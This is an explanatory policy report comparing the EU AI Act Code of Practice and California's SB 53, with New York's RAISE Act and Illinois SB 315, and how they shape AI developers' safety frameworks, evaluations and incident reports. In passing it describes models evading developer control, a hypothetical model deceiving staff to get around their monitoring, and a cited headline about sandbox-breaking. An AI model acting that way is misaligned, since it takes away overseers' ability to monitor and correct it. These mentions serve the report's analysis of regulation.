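# How regulatory mandates shape the safety documentation and testing practices of AI developers

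## What safety documents and tests do AI developers produce, and why did they start?

AI safety documentation describes what severe harm a developer's models could help cause, how the developer tested for that harm, and what it did to limit it. The largest developers began publishing these documents in 2023, before any law required them to. The European Union (since August 2025) and California (since January 2026) now require developers of the most capable models to write many of these documents, and New York will follow in January 2027. Rival companies' documents resemble one another, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law, because the practice began before the rules did.

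In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Four documents related to the release give an idea of the paperwork AI developers produce.

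A system card is the public report that a developer issues with a new model, describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in it. Outside evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, ran others.

A system card covers a single release, while a safety framework is a standing document on how a developer identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic has two safety frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy, which Anthropic wrote for itself and may change at will. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is a compliance framework, which a developer writes to satisfy a named law or code. It covers SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the EU's General-Purpose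 AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

The fourth document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dates from August and gives the company's arguments about how much danger its models pose. It also shows that Anthropic does use its freedom to change its Responsible Scaling Policy at will, with a section on changes since the previous report that include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

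The main tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer sets a threshold (a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards), runs tests, and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

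How developers get from test results to a judgment is the least clearly defined part of the procedure. In November 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, after an exercise in which participants used the model to help with demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 told Anthropic that they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have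 changed it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, organizes its safety documents much as Anthropic does. Its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of the tests for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement by the threshold they relate to. OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6.2 Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold in the other two areas, according to passages that Mowshowitz reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

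Whether the rules reach a given model depends largely on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. A common rule of thumb multiplies three things: the number six, the model's parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives

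6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU presumes "systemic risk" when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, while California's law, SB 53, starts at 10^26. A model between the two thresholds would therefore fall under the stricter European duties but outside the Californian ones. Compute is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for danger. Anthropic (2025), in a post endorsing SB 53, accepted the 10^26 threshold as a starting point and warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

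An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone can download and run. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, published the weights of a new model in November 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Fable or Mythos. The distinction between those versions depends on keeping the weights private, because the filters work only while the company controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

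### From voluntary policies to binding rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three had much in common from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds, matching safeguards and conditions for halting development among their shared features.

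Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists thirteen of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The other three were Meta, xAI and Inflection AI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

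The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, Total Telecom reported in *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. There was no penalty for breaking this promise, and an earlier pledge gave some reason to doubt that companies would keep it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

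So by mid-2024 the leading companies had written frameworks, and many others had promised to write them, while outsiders had little means of holding anyone to the contents. Binding rules arrived over the following years:

- **2 August 2025:** the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect in California.
- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties begin.
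- **1 January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists have studied this kind of resemblance between organisations for decades, mostly in fields far from computing. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed it more to the state and the professions than to market competition. They argued that once a set of organisations becomes a recognisable field, the sensible changes each one makes leave the field as a whole more uniform. They said this happens through compulsion, imitation and shared professional norms.

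Compulsion (their term is "coercive isomorphism") comes from political influence and from an organisation's need to appear legitimate. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a clear case, because the company wrote it to meet SB 53 and the Code. But compulsion can also occur without a law. Two governments hosted the Seoul summit and publicised the list of companies that had signed, and a large developer missing from that list would have faced questions about its absence. On this reading, developers were already under some compulsion in the "voluntary" period, which complicates a simple comparison of the years before and after the laws.

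When an organisation does not know what works, it copies one that seems to know. In 2023 nobody had an established method for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Within eight months of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one that also tied safeguards to capability thresholds. This sequence fits imitation but does not prove it, because all three companies could have drawn on ideas already circulating among safety researchers.

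Professional norms spread through people who share training or a trade body and take the same idea of good work from one employer to the next. The obvious example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Anthropic says that it and others in the industry have shared safety research and accounts of their testing through the forum.

The pressures behind outside testing are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic describes its use of external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which suggests that it is responding to legal requirements. But developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, well before any of the laws applied. The evaluators are also a small profession and can carry methods from one developer to another. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) both tested Mythos 5.2 before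 its release, as Help Net Security noted in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and both have tested OpenAI's models.

### What would show that law caused the change

Convergence means that developers' documents or tests become more alike over time. Compulsion, imitation and professional norms can all cause it, so convergence alone does not show that a law was responsible. The case that a law caused a change is good when the change comes after the law, matches its wording and is absent where the law does not apply. Each of these conditions is weak evidence alone, and each can mislead in a different way.

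Timing is better evidence that a law did not cause a practice than that it did. SB 53 cannot have caused a practice that was already standard in 2024. It might have caused one that appeared in late 2025, before the law was in force, because companies read bills and prepare for them. It therefore makes sense to start from the date when a rule's text was reasonably settled, which can be months before the rule took effect.

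Wording is better evidence of a law's influence, because laws use their own terms. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term. In the system card, Anthropic uses it when describing the Frontier Compliance Framework, but uses "catastrophic risk" when describing the Responsible Scaling Policy. European law therefore seems to have influenced the wording of the first document but not the second. The origin of "catastrophic risk" is harder to infer. SB 53 uses the term, but Anthropic was using it before California's legislators wrote the bill, so a match between a company's document and the statute may mean that legislators followed the company's usage. Anthropic made a similar point in September 2025, when it wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

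The comparison with cases the rule does not cover is the most informative and the hardest to make. One comparison group is developers whose models fall below the compute thresholds, but those companies are mostly smaller and poorer, and may write less for that reason alone. Another is documents published outside Europe and California, but a company that sells everywhere tends to publish one system card for all its markets. A third option is to compare topics within the same document. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a 27-page chapter on model welfare, which concerns whether the model has interests that matter morally. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires such a chapter. If chapters like it spread from company to company as fast as the legally required ones, something other than law is causing much of the spread.

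The conditions can support different conclusions about the same test. Anthropic reports testing whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, and compares the result with a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so the shared wording suggests a link. The timing is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's framework of December 2023 already tracked persuasion as a risk. Before crediting the Code with this test, one would want to know whether developers outside its reach run similar ones.

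A law can also keep developers from cutting back on what they already do, an effect that none of these conditions would detect. Anthropic argued that without SB 53 developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic was arguing for a bill it supported, but the mechanism is plausible. If a law works this way, comparing documents from before and after it would show no change. But if developers keep up the practices the law requires and let others lapse, the law has probably made a difference.

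## What do the European and American rules require a developer to write and test?

Alder, an invented developer, will serve as an example of what the rules require. It has revenue of $2 billion a year and has used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that it plans to sell in California and the EU.

The model used 50 times the EU's compute threshold and five times California's. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Alder's revenue is also well above that threshold, so it has the full set of Californian duties. Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total too, according to the text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), so a developer can cross the threshold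 by modifying a model that began below it.

The European duties come from the AI Act. Article 53 covers every developer of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Code has three chapters that explain how to meet these duties. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. We assume for now that Alder has signed all three chapters.

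### Notification and the safety framework

Alder must first tell the Commission that it has a model above the threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it must do so within two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after Alder learns that it will. Alder may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the safety duties apply unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver, as Kodama and Chen explain in their guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). SB 53 has no such step.

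The notification starts a clock. The Code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), gives Alder four weeks from the notification to approve a safety framework. Approval must also come at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Alder then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to contain:

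- the points during development and use at which Alder will run quick checks on the model, and why it chose them
- the "systemic risk tiers" that Alder uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards that each tier would call for
- an estimate of when Alder will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
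- who in the company is responsible for what, and how Alder will update the document.

The Code requires Alder to define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include for each risk at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Two thresholds like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 would meet the last requirement for a model that had reached only CB-1.

SB 53 requires Alder to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. Five closely match the Code: capability thresholds, safeguards, updates, internal governance, and the security of model weights. The other five are the use of industry standards, the use of outside assessors, the review of assessments before a model is deployed or used extensively inside the company, incident response, and the risks of internal use. Alder could cover both lists in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security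 Framework* (2025), drafted from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, roughly combines the two, drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

The larger difference is who can read the framework. California requires Alder to publish it on its website. Alder may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. Under the Code, the AI Office sees everything, but Alder has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A researcher comparing published frameworks will therefore see more of what California requires than of what Europe requires.

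Both sets of rules also require an annual review. Under the Code, the review must include a written account of any time Alder failed to follow its own framework, and why.

### Which risks the developer must assess

The Code names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model might make it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident more damaging.
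- Cyber offence. A model might enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation. A model might distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.
- Loss of control. People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

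Besides these four, Alder must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to threats to democratic processes.

SB 53 has a single risk category, "catastrophic risk". It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

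The Californian list omits manipulation, and its definition of cyber risk overlaps less with the Code's than it appears to. Suppose Alder finds that its model helps moderately skilled criminals break into hospital networks, with a person directing every step. This is clearly cyber offence under the Code, which covers lowering the barriers for malicious actors, but it probably falls outside SB 53's cyberattack category because a human is in charge. Kodama and Chen call the Californian category "autonomous cyberattacks" for the same reason.

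The Code then requires Alder to complete a procedure before the model goes on the market. Alder identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each could arise. It gathers background information, tests the model, maps the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, Alder must add safeguards and repeat the procedure.

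The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", and independent outside evaluators must normally take part. The rules for the final judgment are much looser. Alder may express its risk estimate as a single word such as "moderate", and it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to justify that choice to the AI Office, but sets no maximum.

SB 53 requires even less, with no list of tests and no standard for running them. Alder must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds and how it uses third parties, and then do what it described. A European regulator could tell Alder that its biology tests were out of date, but California's attorney general would have to show that Alder had failed to run the tests it promised or had misled people about them.

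The Code also requires Alder to decide which attackers it will defend its model weights against. These must include at least insiders and outside criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues define such an outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. SB 53 requires Alder to describe its security practices but lets it choose the level of protection.

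### The reports due at release

By the day the model goes on the EU market, Alder must give the AI Office a Model Report, the most demanding document in either set of rules. The report describes the model and how Alder developed it, and includes the instructions Alder gives the model before a user's conversation begins. It must also explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

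For each relevant evaluation, Alder must report how it ran and scored the test and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The samples let the AI Office check Alder's interpretation of the scores. The report also covers any available findings from outside evaluators and how Alder expects to develop the model over the next six months.

If the AI Office considers that Alder is acting in good faith, Alder may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead. For its most capable models, Alder must normally update the report at least every six months.

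California's transparency report is public and much shorter. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. As a large developer, Alder must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far third parties were involved, and other steps it took under its framework. SB 53 allows developers to include this information in a system card. A company that already published detailed system cards could therefore comply by filling any gaps in its usual document, so the law's effect on system cards will be hard to detect.

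The transparency chapter of the European Code of Practice contains a Model Documentation Form that is unrelated to severe risk. It applies to all general-purpose models, including those far below 10^25 operations, with an exception for some open-source ones. The form covers the model's licence, architecture, size, approved uses, training data, and use of computing power and energy. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must keep the form for ten years, show it to the AI Office on request, and normally give companies that build on the model the information they need within 14 days. Signatories don't have to publish the form. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act's duties.

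### Incidents and internal use

If Alder's model contributes to serious harm after release, the Code's deadline for reporting it depends on the kind of harm. Alder has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when Alder becomes aware that its model was involved, and Alder must report even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

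Under SB 53, Alder must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Alder must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The official form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

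Because the two regimes define incidents differently, Alder could have to report an event in one place and not in the other. If thieves copied the model's weights and nobody was hurt, the Code would require a report within five days. SB 53 covers the theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so Alder would probably not have to report it to California. If the model instead deceived Alder's staff during ordinary work to get around their monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require a report even if no harm followed. The Code's deadlines depend on harm or a security breach, so under the Code Alder might only have to reconsider its Model Report.

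The last Californian duty covers developers' internal use of their own models for work such as programming and research, which sometimes begins before anyone outside has access. SB 53 requires Alder to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, unless Alder specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have trouble judging whether they contain careful analysis.

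### What happens if the developer does not sign the Code

If Alder had refused to sign, its duties under the AI Act would still apply, but it would have to show compliance another way. Article 55 requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Kodama and Chen note that Meta is in this position. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is also in this position for transparency and copyright, because it signed only the safety chapter.

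According to the European Commission's answers to questions about signing the Code, a company that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

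A developer that rejects the Code may therefore still have to address it point by point. If Alder had rejected it because it objected to assessing harmful manipulation, it could leave that subject out of its framework. But a gap analysis would show the omission, and Alder would have to explain why it still complied with Article 55, which might be more trouble than writing the assessment.

This pressure has limits. The gap analysis is only an example of what a company could submit, and the Commission may not make the extra requests. Alder could use other methods if it could defend them. Signing gives no immunity either, since under the Code adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Still, the arrangement is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by compulsion, and it affects the comparisons that could show whether law caused a change. Meta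 never signed, but it has its own reasons to write documents that follow the Code's headings, which makes it less useful as a control.

### California's penalty for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 specifies the topics a large frontier developer's framework must cover, leaves most of the content to the developer, and then makes that content binding. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance.

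If Alder's framework promises that an outside group will test every new model for biological risks before release, and Alder skips the test once, it has broken the law, even though SB 53 doesn't require such a test. A competitor whose framework promised only to "consider" outside testing could lawfully skip it. More precise and ambitious promises carry greater legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely or promise less, and to keep the legally binding framework separate from a more ambitious voluntary policy.

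The statute provides some protection against this by making the framework public, so customers, journalists and legislators can see if it is weak. If Alder makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But no official has to approve the justification, so Alder could openly lower a standard and then comply with the lower one.

Outsiders will also rarely know whether Alder did what it promised. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Alder must give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

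California's maximum penalty for one violation is small for a company of Alder's size, at 0.05% of annual revenue, though several violations could add up. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder that means up to $60 million. The European maximum is far larger, but the Californian penalty is easier to connect to a specific broken promise, and a public lawsuit would do damage beyond the penalty itself.

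### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027 Alder would have to comply with two more state laws if it also did business in those states, and both borrow heavily from California's. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

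New York adopted California's language for the framework and the transparency report, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kodama and Chen, writing two months before Hochul signed the amendments, thought New York's frameworks would have to be more detailed than California's.

The clearest difference is how quickly Alder would have to report a critical safety incident. It would have 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it could not delay the report by prolonging its investigation. If there is imminent danger, it would also have to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours.

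New York also requires a disclosure statement naming the company's major owners, which California does not. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the documents and can write further rules, so New York's requirements may grow without another vote in the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers under SB 53.

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent audit of frontier developers every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of compliance. The auditor would check whether Alder meets its obligations, not test whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins'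 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million, and that the state's emergency management agency will administer the law. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gave the incident deadline as 72 hours, but that article appeared before Pritzker signed the bill, so the final deadline may differ.

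| | EU Code (safety chapter) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| **Main documents** | Safety framework and Model Report for the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Public framework and transparency report; confidential summaries on internal use | As SB 53, plus an ownership disclosure statement | Public account of safety practices |
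| **Outside evaluation** | Independent evaluators normally test the model | None required; the developer describes its use of third parties | As SB 53 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| **Incident deadlines** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, according to Gadget Review |
| **Maximum penalties** | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
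| **Start** | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties later |

The shortest deadline is likely to shape the internal procedures of a company that operates in all four places. Alder has little reason to run a 15-day process for California when the same event could require a report to New York in three days and to Brussels in two. The American laws also resemble one another because legislators copied California's text. If developers' American documents grow more alike after January 2027, the shared wording will be one likely reason, and it will be hard to attribute the change to any one state's law.

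### Federal law and pre-emption in December 2026

A federal statute can override state law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute for AI and no comprehensive AI law, so SB 53 remained in force and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on schedule.

Attempts to block state AI laws began before SB 53 became law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer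 protection law, sought comments on a policy statement in which it claims that existing federal rules already override some state AI laws.

None of these measures repeals a state law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which differs in scope from SB 53, but Colorado replaced it with a milder version before any judge ruled.

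The federal government can still influence state legislation without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, much like SB 53, that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter may not have been the only reason.

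The leading proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they released a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Later that month, 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers above 10^26 operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on these developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and the word "new" leaves it unclear how the bill would affect laws already in force.

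On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. A federal deadline of seven days for reporting incidents, for example, would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. Other comparisons would be harder, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one on audits but weaker on reporting, and somebody would have to decide which law protects people more. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

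California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If the office did so, Alder could report an incident to the federal government instead of to California.

The prospects for a federal statute depend on the new Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January after winning them in November's elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think the states may move faster. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, called for one national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, accepted that catastrophic risks are a federal matter but opposed freezing state law for three years.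 "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

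## Have developers' safety documents become more alike under the rules?

Developers' safety frameworks already had much the same outline before the Code was final or SB 53 had passed. The rules then led Anthropic and OpenAI to each write a compliance framework, which they keep alongside their voluntary policy. Both compliance frameworks cover risks for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold. The documents therefore list more similar risks than before, but there is much less sign that they are more precise about those risks.

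### The outline they already shared

METR has compared the published frameworks several times. In August 2024 METR had only the three earliest policies to work with. By December 2025 METR could compare twelve. The nine newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it |
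|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's contains four.

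The rules explain little of this overlap. METR (2025) was already using a list of nine shared elements in March of that year, four months before the final Code and about six months before SB 53 became law. Most of the elements date back to the first three policies. Companies that had promised in Seoul to write a framework could consult those published policies, so imitation is a likely explanation. The policy of the Emirati company G42, for instance, contains all nine elements.

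Policies that share an outline can still differ widely in what each company would measure. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons in some form. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Amazon's threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, judged against other public research and tools. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, while OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Amazon's.

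xAI measured something else again. It tested its models on restricted questions about biology and chemistry and required them to answer fewer than one in 20. That is a test of how often a model refuses, and a very capable model with well-trained refusals would pass it. Under OpenAI's threshold the same model could require extra safeguards.

METR also noted that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use, and that xAI and Magic relied on numerical benchmarks more than most developers. It described these differences in almost the same words in March and December 2025, which may mean that the policies had not become more alike on these points, or only that METR saw no need to revise the passage.

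### A second document for regulators

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. (Microsoft's older voluntary policy has the same title.)

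Comparing the two documents in each pair gives better evidence of the law's influence than comparing companies. Both documents come from the same company and cover the same models, but only one exists to satisfy regulators. If a risk appears in the compliance framework but not in the voluntary policy, the law is the most likely reason.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves two purposes. It is the company's public framework under SB 53, and it is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. Much of its language comes from one text or the other, but some of the most important parts come from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework:

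| Part of OpenAI's compliance framework | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| Four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The Code |
| Cyber and CBRN risk as lowering "barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing an attack's impact | The Code, nearly word for word |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53 |
| Being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The Code |
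| A model evading its developer's controls, or acting in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them | SB 53 |
| A changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | SB 53 |
| The two higher tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN | The Preparedness Framework |

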